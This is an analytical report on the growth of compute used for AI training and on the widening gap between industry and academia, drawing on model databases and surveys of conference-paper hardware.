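Nobody knows for certain why frontier growth slowed. Epoch AI suggests that until about 2018 experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took time to build.

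Training compute for language models grew at the 9.5-fold rate because they started far below the largest game-playing and image models and caught up with them around 2020, at about the time of GPT-3. After that, the largest language models used the most training compute of any models, and their growth slowed to about fivefold.

The choice of sample also matters for forecasts. Epoch AI checked what someone could have predicted in mid-2020, when GPT-3 held the record for language models with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. In the data up to then, training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates over the three and a half years to Google's Gemini Ultra gives about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25, falls between them, but the range is too wide to have been much use in planning a cluster.

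### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

More recent data have hardly changed the long-run averages. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. Our World in Data, a publisher of charts and statistics that uses Epoch AI's database, gave a rate of 4.3 times a year in December 2026. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the total growth among the top five language models since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold.

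The largest estimated runs give a less steady picture:

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

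Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The record only doubled in the 19 months from Grok-3 to GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest estimate so far. If it had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased about 13-fold, to 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

This may be a real slowdown in the size of single runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reported that companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find the best training methods before committing to long runs. Developers also had some reason to doubt that size alone would make models much better. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

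But the apparent slowdown could also be an artifact of the data. Even if both estimates were precise enough for Epoch AI's best grade, the true ratio of GPT-6 Astra's training compute to Grok-3's could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10. Larger runs may also be missing from the data. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, but it graded only nine estimates as high-precision and gave no number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

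Growth over a short period is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4 times a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. The fivefold rate is well supported as an average since 2020, but it is weak evidence about growth in 2026.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

The hardware formula for training compute (number of chips × time × speed) also splits the growth in compute into three factors. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth multiple divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

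| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | About 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | About 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | About 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Better utilization may have added about 1.1 times a year, but data on it were available for only 22 models.

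The length of a run cannot keep growing for long. A developer that starts a run early gets more training time but commits to older chips and methods. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *r*. The compute of a run that begins *L* years before a fixed deadline, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, is then proportional to *L* × e^(−*rL*), which is highest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware performance per dollar rises 1.35 times, so *r* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is about 8.6 months.

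Training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit around May 2027, give or take a couple of years. If they then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

### What the growth costs

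Growth in compute also equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Their product is 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth, so spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, when they spread the price of the chips over their useful life.

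This split matters for universities because anyone with money can buy better chips, but not everyone can get a larger budget. At these rates, a group with a constant budget gets about 1.5 times as much compute each year, while the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold. The group falls behind by a factor of 3.4 a year, or more than 400 in five years.

In 2018, OpenAI believed that the hardware used for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run alone cost $490 million and used 310 GWh of electricity and 246 million H100-hours, about 250 times the GPU-hours of Olmo 3's main pre-training phase. Epoch AI got the same cost from rental prices of about $2 per H100-hour as from depreciation and electricity. This match does not confirm the GPU-hour figure, because both calculations start from it, and it is based on vague public statements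 by xAI. The figure fits the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP only if the chips averaged about 57% of their 16-bit peak, which would be unusually high, or did part of the work in a faster 8-bit format.

### Training runs and the world's stock of chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year for the computing capacity of the world's installed AI chips. This rate doesn't measure growth in training compute alone, because the chips also run finished models for customers. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives the same rate for total capacity since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, You reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

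Compute for the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, faster than the world's stock of computing power, but most of the difference comes from longer runs. Runs have become 1.4 times as long each year, which uses 1.4 times the compute on the same number of chips. The computing power in use at any one moment has therefore grown about 3.6 times a year, only slightly faster than the world's stock, so the largest run's share of the world's chips has risen slowly.

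## Model databases: who trained the largest models

In the early 2010s, universities trained most of the models that used a lot of compute for their time. Companies now train nearly all of them, and university groups on their own produced about 1% of the notable models of 2025. These figures come from Epoch AI's database, which records who developed each model and is also the source of the growth rates. The database provides strong evidence about the largest training runs but weaker evidence about how many good models universities produce, because some of its criteria for notability favour companies.

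### From two-thirds to a tenth

Besiroglu and colleagues used an early version of the database, with 650 notable models, in a study that also covers conference hardware, research topics and code release. They kept the models whose training compute was in the top quarter for their period, and they call these models large-scale. A 2012 model could therefore qualify with a tiny fraction of the compute that a 2022 model needed.

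Academic labs produced about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams have dominated since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022. Collaborations have accounted for about 20% since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s.

The figure for the early 2010s rests on very few models. Epoch AI's September 2025 table of notable models has compute estimates for only 28 models from 2010 to 2013. The top quarter would be seven models, so reclassifying one of them would change the academic share by 14 percentage points. The true share could easily have been 50% or 80%, but both are far above 10%.

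Besiroglu and colleagues also counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022. Industry-only teams produced 16 of them, and an academic-only team produced one. The gap was especially wide for self-supervised models, which learn by predicting parts of raw data, without human labels. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model.

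This comparison no longer holds. Epoch AI's table includes GLM-130B, a language model that Tsinghua University released in August 2022, trained with an estimated 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 13% of the estimate for Google's Minerva, the largest model of that year. ProtT5 was also not a purely academic project, since the table lists Nvidia and Google among the developers of a smaller version.

Besiroglu and colleagues offer four explanations for the divide. Universities have less money for chips, and few employ the specialists needed to run large clusters. Many leading company labs belong to or partner with cloud providers. Academics also study a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute. A database of finished models cannot separate these explanations, because a university group that couldn't afford a large run looks the same as one that never wanted one.

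### The count for 2025

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (92%), collaborations five, academia one and other organisations two. OpenAI (19 models), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for much of the industry total.

The 1% academic share is not directly comparable with the earlier shares of 65% and 10%, because it covers all notable models, whereas they cover only the top quarter by compute. Epoch AI has also added a criterion for expensive training runs since Besiroglu and colleagues did their analysis.

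How mixed teams are classified makes little difference to the 2025 result. Even if all five collaborations and both "other" models counted as academic, the academic share would be 8%.

Counts for past years also change as the database grows. Stanford HAI used a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and warns that its yearly totals may not match the previous edition's, because Epoch AI keeps adding new and older models. The full database, including models that are not notable, had 3,545 entries on 13 June 2026, by Epoch AI's count, and more than 3,700 by late November.

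Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put industry's share at 60% for 2023 and nearly 90% for 2024. Access to chips can hardly have changed that much in a year, so part of the jump probably comes from how and when models enter the database.

### The largest run in each sector

The comparison below sets the largest academic-only run in Epoch AI's table against the largest industry-only run from the same year. It classifies teams by the organisations that Epoch AI lists, and covers the years with a clear academic leader.

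| Year | Largest academic-only run (FLOP) | Largest industry-only run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | DNN EM segmentation, IDSIA: 4.8 × 10^17 | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner, Google: 6.0 × 10^17 | 1.3 |
| 2013 | Visualizing CNNs, New York University: 5.3 × 10^17 | DistBelief NNLM, Google: 2.6 × 10^18 | 5 |
| 2014 | VGG16, Oxford: 1.2 × 10^19 | SNM-skip, Google: 3.0 × 10^20 | 25 |
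| 2015 | DCNN, Maryland and Rutgers: 4.8 × 10^17 | AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind: 3.8 × 10^20 | 790 |
| 2016 | PolyNet, Chinese University of Hong Kong: 6.4 × 10^19 | GNMT, Google: 6.6 × 10^21 | 100 |
| 2017 | Libratus, Carnegie Mellon: 5.5 × 10^20 | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind: 6.5 × 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 2018 | YOLOv3, Washington: 1.3 × 10^19 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d, Facebook: 8.7 × 10^21 | 670 |
| 2022 | GLM-130B, Tsinghua: 3.5 × 10^23 | Minerva, Google: 2.7 × 10^24 | 8 |
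| 2024 | RDT-1B, Tsinghua: 4.1 × 10^22 | Llama 3.1-405B, Meta: 3.8 × 10^25 | 930 |

The ratio fluctuates from year to year because it depends on only two models each year, often from different fields. For example, RDT-1B controls robots, while Llama 3.1 is a language model.

The near-tie in 2017 is misleading. OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over 200 times the estimate in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI's estimate presumably leaves out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Libratus, a poker program, also developed its strategy through self-play, so a fair comparison would include self-play compute for both programs. With OpenAI's figure, the ratio for 2017 is about 270.

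In 2019–2021 and 2023, many of the highest academic entries build on a company's pre-trained model or involve a partner whose status is unclear. For example, Epoch AI lists 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and one chip for FinGPT-13B, a 2023 financial language model from three American universities. A single H100 running at 40% utilization would need about 13 years to do that much computation. The 6*ND* shortcut gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, so the universities' own training was probably a tiny part of the total.

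The September 2025 table has no compute estimate for any academic-only model from 2025, so GLM-130B still held the academic record three years after its release. By then, the industry record was Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,400 times as much.

Missing estimates can also understate academia's compute. The table lists 512 chips but no compute figure for New York University's Cambrian-1-34B, released in 2024, whereas RDT-1B used 48 chips. If Cambrian-1 took ten times as much compute as RDT-1B, the 2024 ratio would fall from 930 to 93, which is still well beyond what errors in two good estimates could produce.

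The table does not support a precise growth rate for either sector. Between the 2012 and 2024 entries, the compute used in the largest training run grew by a factor of 2.6 a year in academia and 4.5 in industry. If the comparison ends in 2022 instead, the factors are 4.0 for academia and 4.7 for industry. GLM-130B accounts for nearly all of the change in the academic rate.

Data on computing clusters give a steadier estimate of how quickly the sectors are diverging. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year in industry and 1.9 a year in government and academia. At those rates, the ratio between the sectors increases by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is between the two factors calculated from training runs, about 1.7 and 1.15.

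### How a model becomes notable

These counts include a model if it meets at least one of Epoch AI's notability criteria, some of which are much easier for companies to meet.

| Criterion | Rule | Likely effect on the sector counts |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | More than 5,000 | Favours older papers in both sectors |
| Training cost | More than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater | Strongly favours companies |
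| Use | More than a million monthly active users | Strongly favours companies |
| State of the art | Best existing model for a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark | Favours companies where more compute brings better scores |
| Historical significance | A significant advance or a clear influence on later work | Probably favours older academic work |
| Staff discretion | At least as notable as models that meet the other criteria | Unclear |

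The cost threshold is now well above $1 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, which would put the 1% threshold at about $4.9 million. The main pre-training phase of Ai2's Olmo 3 took 977,000 H100-hours, or about $2 million at $2 an hour, so the model would not have qualified on that cost alone. It still appears in Stanford HAI's charts of notable models, so it presumably met another criterion.

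A company can therefore get a model onto the list by spending enough on it, while a university group has to qualify through results or influence. This biases a count of notable models towards industry, but it matters much less for identifying who trained the largest models, because a cost rule is unlikely to exclude any of them.

Besiroglu and colleagues recognised a similar problem with the use criteria, since companies have ready access to large numbers of customers. They therefore excluded models that qualified only through wide use or deployment in a notable setting. Their examples are Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, Codex and AlphaFold 2. The total of 650 models is from before this exclusion. The cost criterion was added after the version they used, so it cannot have affected their shares.

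Their filter does not remove the advantage that compute gives on benchmarks. A company that trains a larger model will often get the best score, and the model then counts as state of the art. The filter also cannot correct for academic models that nobody added to the database. Epoch AI looks for models partly through news coverage and the releases of leading industry labs, so a university group without a press office is easier to miss. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

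Epoch AI's main data page still gives the citation threshold as 1,000 instead of 5,000, and it is unclear which threshold applied to which entries. Under either, a 2012 paper has had far longer to qualify than a 2024 paper. Besiroglu and colleagues largely avoided this advantage for older papers by using a relative threshold, the top 10% of machine learning publications from the same five-year period.

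Raising the academic share for 2025 from 1% to 10% by removing company models would mean removing 85 of the 87. Even a very strict rule against expensive or widely used models is unlikely to exclude that many. Adding ten missing academic models would have the same effect, and it is quite plausible that the database lacks that many. Missing academic models are therefore a larger risk than an excess of company models.

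Neither bias explains why the largest models came from industry. Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* list includes models above 10^23 FLOP, whether or not they are notable. In a version from early 2025, the 15 models with the highest compute estimates all came from industry, and the lowest of those estimates was 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A university could not easily have hidden a training run of that size, since it would have used about 45 times as much compute as GLM-130B.

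### What a collaboration tells us about compute

Collaborations make it harder to tell who trained a model, because a university can help develop one without providing any of the chips. For example, Stanford HAI's ranking for 2025 credits the University of Illinois with three models. The university's partners that year included Stability AI and Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's table.

Tsinghua's GLM project has moved towards industry. The table lists only Tsinghua as the developer of GLM-130B. For GLM 4.5, released in 2025, it lists both the university and Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua. The estimated training compute for GLM 4.5 is 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13 times that for GLM-130B. A university's name on such a model shows that its researchers took part, but is poor evidence that other researchers on campus could train something similar.

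Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that collaborations let knowledge pass between the sectors and helped academics move into industry. They see the rise in joint projects as a forerunner of industry's current dominance. This is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. Both collaborations and industry-only projects could have grown because large training runs became more useful and more expensive.

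Changes in how collaborations are defined make their trend hard to follow. Our World in Data's *Researcher Affiliation And Domain Type In Notable AI Systems Data (Epoch, 2023)* used "academia" only for teams whose authors all had academic affiliations. A team with nine university authors and one company author was a "collaboration, academia-majority". Under Epoch AI's current 30% rule, the same team would count as academic. An apparent fall in collaborations between two versions of the data could therefore be partly due to the change in definition.

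The "Other" category can also differ between sources. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* puts any combination of organisation types with fewer than 20 notable models under "Other". Its "Other" total may therefore include mixed teams, so it is not directly comparable with Stanford HAI's.

### State-backed institutes

The largest training runs outside ordinary companies have often depended on state-backed institutes. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models trained outside industry. They infer that the compute divide between industry and academia may be smaller in China.

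Epoch AI's table includes several examples:

| Model | Developers | Released | Estimated training compute | Compared with the largest industry-only run up to then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Chinese state laboratory | December 2021 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 50% |
| InternLM | SenseTime and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute | July 2023 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
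| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 18% |

Both Chinese models in the table had a company among their developers, so they are not evidence of what the state institutes could have trained alone. Falcon-180B is a clearer case, since its training was government-funded and no company is listed as a partner. It suggests that the exception depends more on state funding than on anything particular to China.

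The inference that the divide is smaller in China is fairly weak. Chinese institutes could account for many of the large non-industry models only because universities elsewhere trained so few. A better test is to compare Chinese universities with Chinese companies. GLM-130B, released in 2022, used about a third of the estimated compute of ERNIE 3.0 Titan, released eight months earlier, so the gap was small.

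By 2024, the gap in training compute between Chinese companies and Chinese universities was large. The estimated training compute for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about 80 times that for Tsinghua's RDT-1B. The estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro was about 600 times that for RDT-1B, although Epoch AI grades the Doubao-pro figure as Speculative. Chinese universities may have had an advantage over universities elsewhere for a while, but these data do not show that they have kept pace with Chinese companies.

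State-backed institutes have not kept up with the frontier either. Falcon-180B still has the highest compute estimate of any model from a state-backed institute in the September 2025 table, but the estimate for Grok 4 is about 130 times as high. The nonprofit Ai2 used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the main pre-training phase of Olmo 3, roughly three times the compute of GLM-130B but only about 0.2% of the estimate for Grok 4.

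### Fewer academic models, or more company models?

The academic share of notable models can fall even when universities produce as many as before, if companies produce many more. The table below combines yearly totals from Stanford HAI with approximate counts of academic-only models, based on the organisations in Epoch AI's table. The academic figure for 2025 is Stanford HAI's own.

| Year | All notable models | Academic-only models | Academic share |
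|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 33 | About 22 | 67% |
| 2017 | 55 | About 18 | 33% |
| 2019 | 68 | About 12 | 18% |
| 2023 | 119 | About 16 | 13% |
| 2024 | 98 | 3 or 4 | 3–4% |
| 2025 | 95 | 1 | 1% |

From 2014 to 2023, the academic share fell by a factor of about five, but the number of academic models fell by only about a quarter. Most of the decline in share came from growth in the number of models produced outside academia. If universities had still produced 22 notable models in 2023, and everyone else had produced as many as they actually did that year, the academic share would have been about 18%, not much above the actual 13%.

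These counts are of models, not research projects. Four of the eight academic models from 2012, for example, are versions of dropout, a training technique from the University of Toronto, applied to different datasets. A small difference in how Epoch AI divides a paper into models can therefore noticeably change the academic total.

After 2023, the number of academic models also fell, from about 16 to almost none. This decline may be real. University groups may have found it harder to reach the state of the art as the best scores came to depend on larger models, and some may have turned to studying or adapting company models. Such work can be influential without producing a model that meets the criteria.

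Delays in recognition probably explain part of the drop. In notes that the investment firm BOND reprinted in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stanford HAI's 2025 edition warns that a count of zero academic models does not mean universities produced no notable ones. It adds that academic papers often take years to gain recognition, whereas a company's expensive or popular model can qualify almost at once.

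When Epoch AI compiled its September 2025 table, models from 2023 had had 20 to 32 months to attract attention, while models from 2024 had had only 8 to 20. A fair comparison would count both years' models at the same age. Until someone does that, the fall in the number of academic models since 2023 is much less certain than the fall in academia's share over the preceding decade.

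## Conference papers: the hardware that authors report

Databases of notable models add roughly a hundred models a year, a tiny part of machine learning research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 12,026 papers in 2024 at five leading AI conferences, where the field publishes most of its work. The gap between industry and academia looks much smaller in conference papers than among the largest training runs. In language research, papers with company authors typically report about twice as much computing power as other papers, whereas the largest company training runs have often used hundreds of times the compute of the largest academic ones.

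### Why these studies count chips

Few conference papers give enough detail to estimate training compute. Besiroglu and colleagues randomly sampled 519 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, and could infer the training compute of only 109 models. Some of the other papers probably did not involve training a new model, since only 94 of the 565 papers in another of their NeurIPS samples presented one.

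Many papers name their GPUs but don't report how heavily they used them. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, checked 240 language-processing papers that named their GPUs for running times, numbers of runs, tokens processed or any other sign of usage. Only 92 had one, and the details varied too much to convert into a common unit such as GPU-hours.

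Researchers who study conference papers therefore usually compare the hardware itself. Chen and colleagues define a paper's reported GPU capability as

capability = max (*n* × *p*)

where *n* is the number of GPUs of one type that the authors say they used, and *p* is that type's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. If a paper mentions several set-ups, only the most powerful one counts. For example, a paper that used eight V100s for one experiment (1,000 TFLOP/s) and four A100s for another (1,248 TFLOP/s) has a capability of 1,248 TFLOP/s. Adding the two could count the same work twice.

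Capability is a speed, so it doesn't reflect how long the chips ran. The 26-minute *s1* run used 16 H100s, with a capability of about 15,800 TFLOP/s, which is high for a conference paper. Four A100s could do the same arithmetic in about five and a half hours at the same utilization, if the model fitted in their memory. A group that ran four A100s for three months could use hundreds of times as much compute as *s1* while reporting less than a tenth of the capability.

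### A handful of GPUs

Hao and colleagues searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 for terms such as "large language model". They found 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Among the papers that gave a number of GPUs, the median was four and the mean was 46, because a few papers reported very large clusters.

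Four GPUs are far too few to pre-train a large language model, but only 13% of these papers focused on pre-training, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. About 49% of the papers studied inference, and 36% adapted or analysed models after pre-training. Meta's open-weight Llama models appeared most often, and Meta had already done the most expensive part of the work by pre-training them.

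The typical set-up has become much more powerful. Chen and colleagues collected 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) between 2020 and 2025. The median reported capability rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020, less than the peak of a single V100, to 1,248 TFLOP/s in 2025, equal to the peak of four A100s. Newer chips account for much of the increase. The V100 was the most common GPU until 2022, and the A100 has been since. Authors also moved from one or two GPUs to between three and eight. In 2025, only 11.7% of papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more.

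This is growth of about 1.7 times a year. The computing power that the largest training runs use at any one moment has grown about 3.6 times a year, so the gap between the typical paper and the frontier has roughly doubled each year. The typical paper is also far behind the better-funded nonprofits. Olmo 3 ran on 1,024 H100s for most of its main pre-training phase, about 800 times the computing power of the hardware in the median 2025 paper.

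Part of the measured rise may come from fuller reporting. When a paper named a GPU but did not report how many were used, Chen and colleagues assumed a single GPU in some of their descriptive analyses. In 2020, about half of the papers that named a GPU did not report the number, compared with about one in seven in 2025. If the medians include these papers, the 2020 median is too low.

In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported capability, so the average paper in that group had 21 to 36 times the capability of the average paper outside it. But up to about 30% of the papers in this analysis had no stated GPU count, and the analysis again treated them as single-GPU papers. This understates the capability of the lower four-fifths, so the true concentration is probably somewhat lower. It would still be high, because a few large clusters can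 make up most of a total.

**Do authors report all the GPUs they used?** Often they don't. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors, whom they recruited through university mailing lists and social media, about 312 papers. For 140 of these papers they could compare the author's answer with the number in print:

| Author's answer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More GPUs than in print | 65 | 46.4% |
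| The same number | 54 | 38.6% |
| Fewer GPUs than in print | 21 | 15.0% |

Some respondents explained that their paper left out some of their experiments. Others had used several clusters and described only the one that produced most of their results. Respondents who gave a higher number than their paper outnumbered those who gave a lower one by three to one. Lapses of memory may account for some of the mismatches, but random lapses would raise the number about as often as they lowered it.

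The GPU counts reported in papers therefore tend to be too low. The percentages don't show by how much, so they can't be used to correct the counts. They also can't show whether companies understate their hardware more than universities do, because only 36 responses came from first authors in industry, compared with 267 from those in academia.

### How far ahead are company papers?

The three studies give very different answers:

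| Study | Papers | What counts as industry | What they compare | Industry's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | NeurIPS 2021 | Any company co-author | Mean peak speed | 5 times |
| Chen and colleagues | Three language conferences, 2020–2025 | Any company affiliation | Average of log capability, allowing for year, conference and topic | 1.85 times |
| Hao and colleagues | Foundation-model papers, 2022–2024 | Senior author's first institution | Ranking by number of GPUs and by TFLOP/s | No significant difference |

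Besiroglu and colleagues took their hardware data from 2,333 papers. NeurIPS accepted only about that many papers in 2021, so the total probably includes some that gave no usable details. The researchers also report that around 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best academic set-ups. "Best" could mean the single most powerful academic set-up or a group near the top, but either way, most industry teams had hardware within the academic range.

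The fivefold lead is a ratio of means, which a few very large clusters can dominate. Suppose ten academic papers and nine company papers each use eight GPUs, and a tenth company paper uses 512. The company mean is then 7.3 times the academic mean, although the medians are identical. Chen and colleagues compare averages of logarithms, which would put the lead at 1.5 times. In a ranking, the two groups would look nearly alike. So some of the disagreement could arise even if all three teams had studied the same papers.

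Chen and colleagues also break their result down by type of team. Each row compares one kind of paper with all other papers in the sample:

| Kind of paper | Reported capability |
|---|---|
| At least one company | 84.8% higher |
| At least one company and one university | 56.8% higher |
| Institutions from more than one sector | 44.6% higher |
| Institutions from more than one country | 7.0% higher, which could be chance |

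These categories overlap, so Chen and colleagues also put them all into one model, together with the number of institutions. In that model, papers from companies without a university partner have nearly three times the hardware capability of comparable academic papers. Multiplying the coefficients gives about 1.7 times for papers by a company and a university together. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the collaboration figures as separate institutional effects, but it is plausible that companies working alone have the most hardware, collaborations have less, and universities working alone have the least.

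The result from Hao and colleagues is harder to explain. In the data from Chen and colleagues, a lead of 85% is about 17 times its standard error. Hao and colleagues had GPU counts for about a fifth as many papers, but a lead of that size should still have stood out.

Their senior-author rule puts many collaborations in the academic group, which makes the comparison less clear, but the effect can't be large. If a quarter of the academic group were collaborations with 1.7 times the usual capability, they would raise the group's typical capability by only about 14%.

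Comparing GPU counts hides more than comparing total speeds, because GPU models differ in speed. Four H100s, for example, have eight times the peak speed of four V100s. This explains why a comparison of GPU counts might find no gap, but not why the result for TFLOP/s is similar.

Poor data are a more likely reason. Hao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract the hardware details from each paper. When two researchers read the 312 surveyed papers, they found a GPU count in 172, but the model had found one in only 116. The list of GPU types in the model's instructions included the V100 and the A100 but not the H100 or Google's TPUs. Google published more of these foundation-model papers than any other institution except perhaps Microsoft, so leaving out its chips could easily remove some of the most powerful company set-ups from the data.

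Chen and colleagues tested their extraction more thoroughly, comparing four language models' answers with human annotations of 400 papers. The model they used scored 0.88 out of 1 for getting both the type and number of GPUs right, on a measure that penalises missed and false answers. Their instructions also covered TPUs.

In a separate analysis that compares institutions instead of papers, Hao and colleagues describe industry as dominant at high TFLOP/s and write of a "growing resource gap between private and academic institutions". This is compatible with the comparison of papers if most company papers use ordinary hardware and a few companies have far more than anyone else. On balance, the evidence suggests that the typical company paper has a moderate lead and that the lead is much larger at the top.

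Readers also can't tell from an author's affiliation who owned the GPUs. A doctoral student, for example, may run experiments on a company's cluster during an internship. Companies fund research outside their own labs too. Among the roughly 1,000 papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, 29% had corporate funding and 86% had government funding.

### Missing reports and missing companies

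Most of the papers in these studies don't report enough hardware to measure capability:

| Study | Detail in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Number of GPUs | 16.5% |
| Hao and colleagues | Type of GPU | 24.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Type of GPU | 49.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Type and number of GPUs | 38.5% |

The figures from Hao and colleagues are lower partly because their software missed some GPU counts. If it missed the same proportion in the full collection as in the surveyed papers, the true share of papers reporting a GPU count would be about 24%. The surveyed papers were also unusually well documented. The software found a GPU count in 37% of them, more than twice the rate in the full collection.

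Among the language-processing papers, the share that gave both the type and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Conference checklists may have contributed to the increase. NeurIPS, for example, uses its checklist to ask authors which chips they used, how much compute each experiment took, and whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper.

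Coakley and colleagues measured how often papers at five conferences described their hardware. At NeurIPS, the share rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the conference introduced its checklist in 2019 and by 11.7 points a year afterwards. Hardware was the only one of seven kinds of detail for which growth in reporting sped up at all five conferences. For the seven together, they found no evidence that checklists made a difference.

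There is little sign that companies report their hardware less often than universities, which would distort the comparison between sectors. Chen and colleagues found that papers with company authors were 1.0 percentage point more likely to give both the type and the number of GPUs, after adjusting for year, conference and topic (95% interval −2.5 to 4.5 points). Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups on all seven kinds of detail, by conference and year. Academic papers did better in 177 comparisons and papers with industry authors in 200, a difference that could be chance.

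These tests can't rule out that companies usually name their hardware but leave it out when a cluster is exceptionally large. Companies would then report as often as universities and still appear to have less hardware than they do. Nobody can test this from the papers alone, because the papers omit the numbers needed.

It matters more that whole projects are missing from conference papers. Coakley and colleagues report that the share of papers with industry authors peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. They suggest that what companies still submit may be essentially academic research, done by people with academic training who follow academic standards. Work closest to a company's products is more valuable if kept secret. Companies usually announce their largest models in their own blog posts and technical reports, which these three studies don't cover.

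Conference papers therefore measure the gap between academics and the company researchers who still publish alongside them. A company could increase its largest training run a hundredfold without changing these figures.

### Acceptance, citations and awards

Better hardware might help a paper get accepted. Hao and colleagues could check this only at ICLR, because the other seven conferences don't release their rejected papers. On average, papers that ICLR rejected had used fewer GPUs and less capability than papers it accepted, and had fewer authors, but the distributions for the two groups were very similar. In their introduction, Hao and colleagues link GPU access to higher acceptance rates across all eight conferences, but rejected papers from one conference can't support a claim that broad.

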